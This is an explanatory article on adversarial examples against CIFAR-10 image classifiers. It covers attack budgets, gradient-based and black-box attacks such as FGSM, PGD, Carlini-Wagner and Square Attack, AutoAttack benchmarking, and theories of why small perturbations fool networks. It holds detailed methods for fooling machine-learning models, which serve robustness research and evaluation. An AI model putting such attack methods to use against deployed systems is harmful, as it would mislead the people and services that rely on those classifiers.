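# Adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and what they mean for today's AI models

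## What is an adversarial example, and what is the CIFAR-10 problem?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The alteration comes after training, and in the best-known cases it is too slight for a person to notice. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a typical case, in which an image classifier labelled a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence and a nearly identical copy as guacamole with 99% confidence.

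Researchers have studied the effect most closely on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs from 2009. The CIFAR-10 problem is to build a classifier that still labels these photographs correctly when an attacker can shift every colour value by a small amount that people hardly notice. Carlini said there had been more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years, and judged progress on this one task very limited.

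### Pixels, scores and loss

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. According to Krizhevsky's download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each value takes one byte, and the 1,024 red values come first, followed by the green and then the blue. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1.

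A classifier is a function that takes those 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, one for each class: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by, usually millions of them, are the model's weights.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model's scores are. A common choice, cross-entropy, turns the ten scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number one might adjust, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. To train a model, a developer computes the gradient with respect to the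 weights, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. In Carlini's words, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He contrasts this with ordinary compiled software, which has no such procedure, so people have to find the bugs one at a time.

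### The definition and the 8/255 budget

Let x be the original image, y its correct label, and δ (delta) a list of 3,072 changes, one for each colour value. The altered image is x′ = x + δ. By the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use, the change succeeds when two conditions hold together:

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first condition means that the class with the highest score is no longer the correct one. The second sets the attacker's budget, ε (epsilon). The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest entry in δ, so the condition limits how much each colour value can change but not how many values can change. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, or x′ would not be an image.

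The size of the change must be capped. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, from which nobody could recover the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early argument for capping the largest change to any single colour value. Ordinary digital images store 8 bits per colour value and discard differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, however many there are.

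The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, eight times that size, so the storage argument does not cover it. Croce and colleagues justify it differently, saying that the field has settled on thresholds at which the picture's true label should stay the same. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, credits Mądry and colleagues with making 8/255 the standard. There is a separate dispute about whether a limit on pixel values is a sensible rule at all.

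The budget allows each colour value to change by about 3% of the range in either direction. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which gives 17 possibilities. A pixel has three such values, so it has 17³ = 4,913 permitted colours, all close shades of the original. If no value starts near 0 or 255, the whole image has 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, or roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros, which is too many to check.

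Small changes to each value add up to a larger total change. If all 3,072 values change by the full 8/255, the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Croce and colleagues also run a separate contest that limits this straight-line distance to 0.5.

### What the attacker knows and wants, and how testers keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute any gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. The CIFAR-10 benchmark assumes the white-box case. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes grey-box cases in between and cautions that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. For example, an attacker who knows that a system sorts animals also knows roughly what kind of pictures its developers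 trained it on. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the altered images on the real target. This often works because adversarial examples made against one model tend to fool others, which is called transfer.

An attack's success depends on how much access the attacker has to the network. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network specifically to resist attack, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under a seven-step gradient attack with full access, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. When the attacker instead ran the same seven steps on a separately trained copy and used the resulting images against the original, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had received only ordinary training. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker the tester assumed.

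Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss on that label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes this as a minimisation within the same ℓ∞ budget. Untargeted attacks are easier because any of the nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 counts, and they are the type the benchmark scores.

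Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share that it labels correctly under *every* change within the attack budget. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so testers run strong attacks and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may cause more errors. To make scores comparable, most testers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones.

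Attack success rate is the share of attempts that give the attacker the intended result. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack changes its answer on 3,000 of those 9,000. Robust accuracy is then 60%, and the attack success rate, counted only over the images the model originally labeled correctly, is 33%.

### From spam filters to neural networks

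Spammers were evading classifiers before anyone had a theory of it. Early filters added up the evidence from the words in a message, so spammers inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message has a cost, and the adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through. If that cost exceeds the value of a delivered message, the adversary leaves the message unchanged. A spammer, for example, gains nothing from an advertisement too garbled to sell the product. Cost therefore limits the changes to a message, as ε limits the changes to an image.

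Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows the filter completely. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and studied an adversary who has to work out the filter's behaviour from outside. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field to 2014, when neural networks came under attack, and so rediscover what the spam researchers already knew.

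Biggio, Corona and colleagues moved from counting words to following gradients in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, online since 2017). Their attacker starts with a malicious sample and changes it step by step, following the gradient that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score. If a step takes the sample beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to that limit. They first tried this on handwritten digits and made a linear classifier classify a "3" as a "7", although the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

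They then tested detectors of malware in PDF files. The detectors counted certain keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector but trained a substitute on only 100 files did nearly as well. Neural networks looked much safer in the same test because their output was so flat in places that the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The attack could proceed once the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. Many later defences looked strong for much the same reason.

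Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in straight-line distance, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, whereas today's benchmark sets a limit on the size of the change in advance. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. Their best-known figure shows assorted pictures that AlexNet, then a leading classifier of everyday photographs, labeled "ostrich" after such changes. The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps.

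Two further findings made this hard to dismiss as a quirk. First, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

The other finding was that adversarial examples can transfer between networks. The researchers split the digit data in half and trained separate networks on each half. Images altered so that one network misclassified all of them caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network trained on the other half. When the researchers made the same changes about 60% larger, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of equal strength caused 2.7%. The two networks therefore shared some weaknesses even though they had no training images in common.

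Szegedy and colleagues did not use CIFAR-10, but Goodfellow and colleagues did a year later, and their one-step attack produced an error rate of 87.15%. They had rescaled the images first, so their perturbation budget of 0.1 is not directly comparable to 8/255.

### Why CIFAR-10, and the puzzle in numbers

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto made CIFAR-10 to evaluate generative models, which produce images, and others then adopted it for classification. It has 6,000 images per class, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the download is about 163 megabytes. Its small size matters more in adversarial research than it would in most fields, because an attack computes a gradient many times for each image, and a developer who trains a model on attacked images has to repeat that for the entire training set on every pass.

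Experiments on handwritten digits take even less compute, but digits soon became too easy. In 2017, the best digit network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy under attack, while their CIFAR-10 network kept about 46%, even though the attacks on digits could change each pixel by far more.

The other attraction is that people find the task easy, though not as easy as researchers often suggest. At 32 by 32 pixels, some animals are just brown smudges. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), people averaged 93.91% on the test images and found cats the hardest class. Researchers gathered 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each test image, for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares human labels of this kind with the predictions of eight models.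 The people were unanimous on 35.7% of images and the models on 83.5%. This gap overstates how much more people disagree, because a group of fifty is more likely than a group of eight to include someone who disagrees or misclicks. When people disagreed, they confused deer with horses and cats with dogs. These mistakes come from blurry originals, unlike a classifier's failure on an adversarial version of a picture it had labelled correctly.

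RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, includes one network with ordinary training and no defence as a point of reference. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%. AutoAttack finds a successful change for essentially all of the roughly 9,500 test images that the network labels correctly. The best defended network on the list has a robust accuracy of about 74%.

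The reference network is not a strong classifier by current standards. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 99.5% clean accuracy for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 98.9% for the median published one, so the task is nearly solved on unaltered images. The collapse under attack is not limited to small images in ten classes. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an undefended face-recognition network scored 95.8% on unaltered photographs and zero under AutoAttack with almost the same budget.

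## How does an attacker find the perturbation?

A CIFAR-10 image has far too many permitted versions to check them all. An attacker who has the weights therefore follows the gradient of the loss, as training does, but takes it with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, roughly as much work as a training step on a single image. Attack methods differ in how they use the gradient and in what they replace it with when the attacker cannot compute it or it is misleading.

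### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived their attack from the simplest kind of classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Adding a change δ to the image adds w·δ to the score. Each entry of δ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε and contributes to the score independently. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker therefore adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

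With 3,072 inputs, weights that all have size 0.01, and the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314), changing one colour value moves the score by only about 0.0003. Changing all of them together moves it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. A score of −0.5 would become +0.46, which under the usual conversion to probabilities takes the classifier from 38% "cat" to 61% "cat".

Random signs change the score far less, because their contributions mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total change is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the change from the chosen signs. A random pattern would have to land nearly 29 standard deviations from its average to move the score by 0.5. The ratio of 55 is the square root of 3,072, the number of values in the image, so the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the image.

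A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a small enough region it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient of the loss in the role of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The attacker then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes a variant that uses the gradient itself instead of its signs. This variant is wasteful under an ℓ∞ budget, since most colour values move by less than the budget allows.

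For a linear classifier the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network the method is only an approximation, and perhaps a worse one than it looks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided straight lines through the input space into segments on which a network is exactly linear, and found significantly more breaks between segments along the attack's direction than along random directions. The slope measured at the starting point therefore becomes inaccurate sooner along the attack's direction than along random ones, which is a good reason to recompute it along the way.

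### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does exactly that. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it runs as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every colour value of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
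4. Return any value that has left the budget, or the range of valid colours, to the nearest permitted value.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with Π for the return to the permitted region:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The red value of 120 in the earlier example can range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 117 and the step is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. If the gradient changes sign once the other pixels have moved, the value comes down again, which is a correction the one-step method can't make.

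Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 during training and twenty in their hardest test. Their defended CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

Projecting inside the loop matters. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied a different budget, which limits the sum of all changes, and added a cap on each colour value. Enforcing the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than running the attack without the cap and clipping the finished result. When the cap is enforced during the attack, later steps can compensate by changing other pixels, whereas clipping at the end only removes part of the perturbation.

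PGD starts from a random point because a network's loss has many local peaks within the budget, and gradient ascent may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended on peaks about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, yet the final losses were all close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on the gradient alone would do much better than PGD.

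That conjecture has held up fairly well, but runs that reach similar losses can still have different outcomes. A tester counts an image as lost if even one run changes the predicted label, and a slightly higher peak may be enough to change it. For the defended CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), restarting the attack from new points lowered accuracy far more than running it for more steps. The paper reported 57.4% accuracy under its own attack and 57.2% under 100 steps without restarts. An outside tester who ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts lowered accuracy to 52.9%, although on a subset of 1,000 test images.

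### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the choice of loss

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fixed a wrong label t and looked for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done before them. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a function that falls to zero or below exactly when the model outputs t. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack never leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the attack grabs at the wrong label and ignores how much it distorts the picture. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for a good value by repeated halving, with twenty rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep colours valid without clipping, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always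 lies between 0 and 1, and let the attack adjust v.

Their lasting contribution was to treat f as a choice that needs testing. They compared seven candidates and found a factor of three between the best and the worst in the size of the resulting changes. They rank cross-entropy, which earlier papers had recommended most, in last place. By their own figures for handwritten digits that seems harsh: cross-entropy always succeeded and needed about a quarter more distortion than the winner on randomly chosen targets, while three other candidates failed on a quarter or more of those targets. The version they settled on uses the margin between raw scores:

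f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z is the set of ten scores, often called logits, that the network converts into probabilities. The first term is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. κ sets how far above the other scores the attack tries to raise the target's score. At κ = 0, the attack stops raising it once it equals the highest of the others.

Cross-entropy can fail badly because it converts scores into probabilities. If the correct class leads its only serious rival by 5 points, the rival's probability is about 0.7%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the lead becomes 500 points and the rival's probability falls to about 1 divided by 10²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it stops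 making progress, whereas the gradient of the margin between raw scores does not vanish in this way.

This had happened with defensive distillation, a defence that reportedly cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, typically 100, and then removes the division when the network goes into use. Carlini and Wagner found that the combined size of the scores averaged 482 on a distilled network, against 5.8 on an ordinary one. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation roughly doubled the change needed on CIFAR-10, from 0.17 to 0.36 in straight-line distance for the easiest wrong label, but this was far less protection than its designers had measured.

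The attack's ℓ∞ version made an undefended CIFAR-10 network output a randomly chosen wrong label every time. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.013, or a little over three of the 255 colour levels. The fast gradient sign method produced the chosen label for only 51% of images, and needed more than twice as much distortion when it succeeded.

In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), Carlini still considered gradient descent the right foundation but thought the original paper's attack "too complicated". Each refinement had added about 5%, and he judged PGD better because it was simpler. Mądry and colleagues' results fit that view. They ran PGD on their CIFAR-10 network with the Carlini-Wagner loss for thirty steps and measured 46.8% accuracy, one point more than with cross-entropy and twenty steps. The choice of loss makes little difference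 when the gradients are informative but can matter a great deal when they aren't, and a tester cannot always tell in advance which is the case.

### Attacks without the weights

A black-box attacker can't compute the target model's gradients, but can train a substitute model and use its gradients instead. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using only the labels that the target returned. They gathered a small starting set, for example ten images of each digit, asked the target to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then used the substitute's gradients to shift each image in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, and sent the shifted images to the target for labelling. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

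The substitute is meant to copy the target's boundaries between classes and need not be very accurate otherwise. Random noise did not work as queries, probably because it looks nothing like the images the target had learned from. Once the substitute was ready, Papernot and colleagues used their full access to it to create adversarial examples, which they sent to the target. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them, and similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The researchers had set up all three models under their own accounts.

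Transfer is much less reliable against a defended network, and the strongest attack on the substitute does not always transfer best. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their network with images made on a separately trained copy, PGD images lowered its accuracy to 64.2%, but images made with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered it only to 78.7%. With full access to the network, the two attacks had been almost equally effective. The Carlini-Wagner images probably transferred worse because the margin loss stops improving once the copy misclassifies an image, so the image ends up just across the copy's boundary and may still be on the correct side of the original's.

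Evidence on which substitute to choose is mixed. Croce and colleagues found that images made against defended networks transfer well to other defended networks but poorly to undefended ones. They also found that images made against undefended networks transfer well to defended ones, whereas Mądry and colleagues' defended network lost barely a percentage point of accuracy to such images. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared substitutes ranging from the weakest to the strongest of 71 defended CIFAR-10 networks and concluded that how robust the substitute is matters little.

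If the system returns its scores as well as its label, the attacker can estimate the gradient directly. The attacker raises one colour value slightly and queries the model, lowers it slightly and queries again, then divides the difference in loss by the difference in colour. This takes two queries per colour value, so a full gradient on CIFAR-10 needs 6,144 queries and twenty steps of PGD would need over 120,000. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many values at once in random patterns and averaging the results, but this makes the estimate noisier.

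The Square Attack doesn't estimate the gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss moved in the right direction. Croce and Hein (2020) allowed it 5,000 queries per image in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fewer than the two-query method needs to estimate one full gradient. It still reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 87.14% to 53.10%. The best white-box attack in the same tests reduced it to 44.28%.

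The hardest case is a system that returns only its final label. A small change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell whether a step helped. But the attacker can measure how far the image must move in a given direction before the label flips. The attacker chooses a pattern of plus and minus signs, moves the image along it until the label flips, and then narrows down the flip point by repeated halving. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the interval. The attacker then alters the pattern and keeps the change if the label flips at a shorter distance. RayS, an attack by Chen and Gu, works roughly this way. Croce and colleagues describe it as the state of the art for label-only access at the time, but add that it tended to overestimate the robustness of defended networks, even compared with what the networks' designers had reported.

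### AutoAttack: a fixed test for every defence

By 2020 a tester had plenty of attacks to choose from, and this was itself a problem. Each had settings, and a designer who chose a poor step size or an unsuitable loss would report a robustness that the network did not have. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take those choices away. It has four parts:

- **PGD with cross-entropy**, run once for 100 steps with automatic step sizes.
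- **PGD with a rescaled margin loss**, run for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong labels.
- **The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB)**, which looks for the smallest change that reaches each wrong label, again with 100 steps per label.
- **The Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The automatic step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so the early steps explore widely. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best result has changed since then. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. The number of steps is the only setting left for the tester to choose, and AutoAttack fixes that too.

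The rescaled loss, which Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio, stops inflated scores from hindering the attack. In its basic form, it subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the correct class's score, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and negates the result. If the correct class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100, but the loss is still −0.5.

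The new loss strengthened the attack more than the automatic step sizes did. Across 43 defended networks, the automatic step sizes lowered average measured accuracy by one or two points compared with the best fixed setting. Replacing cross-entropy with the new loss lowered it by more than five points, from 54.00% to 48.53%.

Unlike PGD, FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image, moves to the closest point on the other side, and then moves back towards the original. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) adds random restarts at half the distance of the best example so far, so each new search starts closer to the original. On many networks FAB adds little to the attacks it is combined with. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves it out of its tests on the grounds that it is much less effective than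 those other attacks.

Running several different kinds of attack guards against any one of them failing. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks, the first by Mądry and colleagues and the others by teams led by Pang and Xiao. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network still classified correctly.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaled margin | FAB | Square | All four |
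|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The choice of white-box attack hardly matters on the first network. A tester who used only cross-entropy would have concluded that the second network was highly robust, although it has no robustness at all. FAB changed none of the third network's answers, and the attack without gradients did best there.

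Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published networks, on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one network, and the gap was more than ten points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench ℓ∞ list, all ranked by AutoAttack.

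A fixed test also misses the same weaknesses every time. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Networks that behave randomly are hard to attack because each query returns a slightly different gradient, so Croce and Hein had to average twenty gradients per step. Croce and colleagues keep such networks off the leaderboard, along with those whose gradients are zero almost everywhere and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify. They also added a warning that appears when the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, because the gradients are then probably unreliable and the score too high. They introduced this rule because of the network by Xiao's team, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran the Square Attack from 30 random starts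 instead of one.

The warning does not help if all four of AutoAttack's attacks optimise the wrong objective. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that gives a CIFAR-10 network twenty outputs instead of ten. Each real class has a dummy partner, and training steers adversarial examples into the partner of their true class. The system then converts dummy classes back to real ones, so "dummy cat" is reported as "cat". AutoAttack lowers the score of the true class, which tends to push the image into the dummy class, so the final answer is still correct. Yu and colleagues' loss lowers both scores together, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. Robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under the new attack, which took no more than three steps to push accuracy below AutoAttack's result.

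## Why do such small changes fool a classifier?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The main explanations concern how small pixel changes add up, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the patterns in the training images, and how a network stores what it has learned. Several of these can be true at once. The hardest fact to explain is transfer, which means that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. A flaw peculiar to one network should not mislead another that learned from different images.

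### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes fool classifiers because classifiers behave much like linear functions, so thousands of tiny changes add up as they would in a weighted sum. This explains why a single gradient step is often enough to fool a classifier and why random noise of the same size has so little effect.

Linearity alone doesn't explain why the sum is so steep. A weighted sum of 3,072 inputs is fragile only if its weights are large relative to the gap between the scores, and linearity doesn't require that. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the steepness of several CIFAR-10 networks by searching around each test image for the largest change in the outputs per unit of change in the most-altered colour value. The average was 426 for a network with ordinary training and 13 for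 one trained to resist attacks. Both networks take 3,072 inputs, so the number of inputs cannot explain the thirtyfold difference.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation no longer holds, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity is a good explanation of why attacks take little compute, but it doesn't explain why a network is so sensitive to small changes.

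### Errors that lie close to everything

Another group of explanations is geometric. In thousands of dimensions, most inputs can be close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if it gets only a tiny share of inputs wrong.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) relies on a theorem about random noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every colour value. By the theorem, the errors are farthest from the other copies when they all lie beyond a single flat boundary. Even then, half of the noisy copies are within 2.33 standard deviations of an error, a straight-line distance of 0.23. The noise moved the image by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, so a typical noisy copy is more than twenty times closer to an error than to the original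 image. This fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. But as Ilyas and colleagues object, the argument doesn't explain why the network makes errors in noise.

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues tested the geometric idea on an artificial task in which a network must tell which of two concentric, high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. Several networks classified most random points correctly, even though nearly all of those points were close to an error. One network made no mistakes on 10 million random points but still had errors elsewhere on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error, given the classifier's error rate.

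That limit applies only if the share is above zero, and a simple rule can solve this task perfectly. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, the rule can separate the spheres at a distance of 1.15 from the centre, and no change shorter than 0.15 will alter a correct answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data and makes almost no errors under attack. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails, however, because a random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from another random point on that sphere but only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere. So the fragility that Gilmer and colleagues found came from what their networks had learned, and the task did not require it.

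Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without the assumption that the classifier makes mistakes and put a condition on the images instead. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per colour value. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or lies within a straight-line distance ε of another label, with a probability of at least

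1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if they fill the cube evenly. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%. An ε of 1 is a small distance in the CIFAR-10 cube, whose diagonal is about 55 long.

Photographs don't fill the cube evenly, though, and the result is very sensitive to this. Let ε be 1.74, the longest straight-line change that the usual limit of 8/255 permits. The formula then gives a probability above zero only if U is below about two billion. If the images of a class avoided just 1% of the range of each colour value and were otherwise spread evenly, U would be (1/0.99)^3,072, or about 26 trillion, and the formula would guarantee nothing. It also guarantees nothing for the ℓ∞ norm, because with ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge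 this weakness and show that their result for the ℓ∞ norm is close to the best possible, so a better proof would not strengthen it much.

Their experiments suggest that the number of pixels does not explain the problem either. They enlarged handwritten digits to 56 by 56 pixels by turning each pixel into a block of four, which gives 3,136 values, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. They proved that this doubles the straight-line change needed to fool the best possible classifier. The length of each image, measured the same way, also doubles, so the change needed is the same relative to the image. Yet CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks for the enlarged digits, with or without training on attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so the digits occupy only a small part of the cube.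 They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a later proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if the images of each class are concentrated enough.

### How far apart the CIFAR-10 classes lie

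CIFAR-10 images of different classes appear to be far enough apart for a robust classifier to be possible. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the closest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 of the 255 colour levels. Between test images and training images of other classes, it was 0.220. An attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels, so the permitted versions of two images could overlap only if the originals were within 16 levels of each other.

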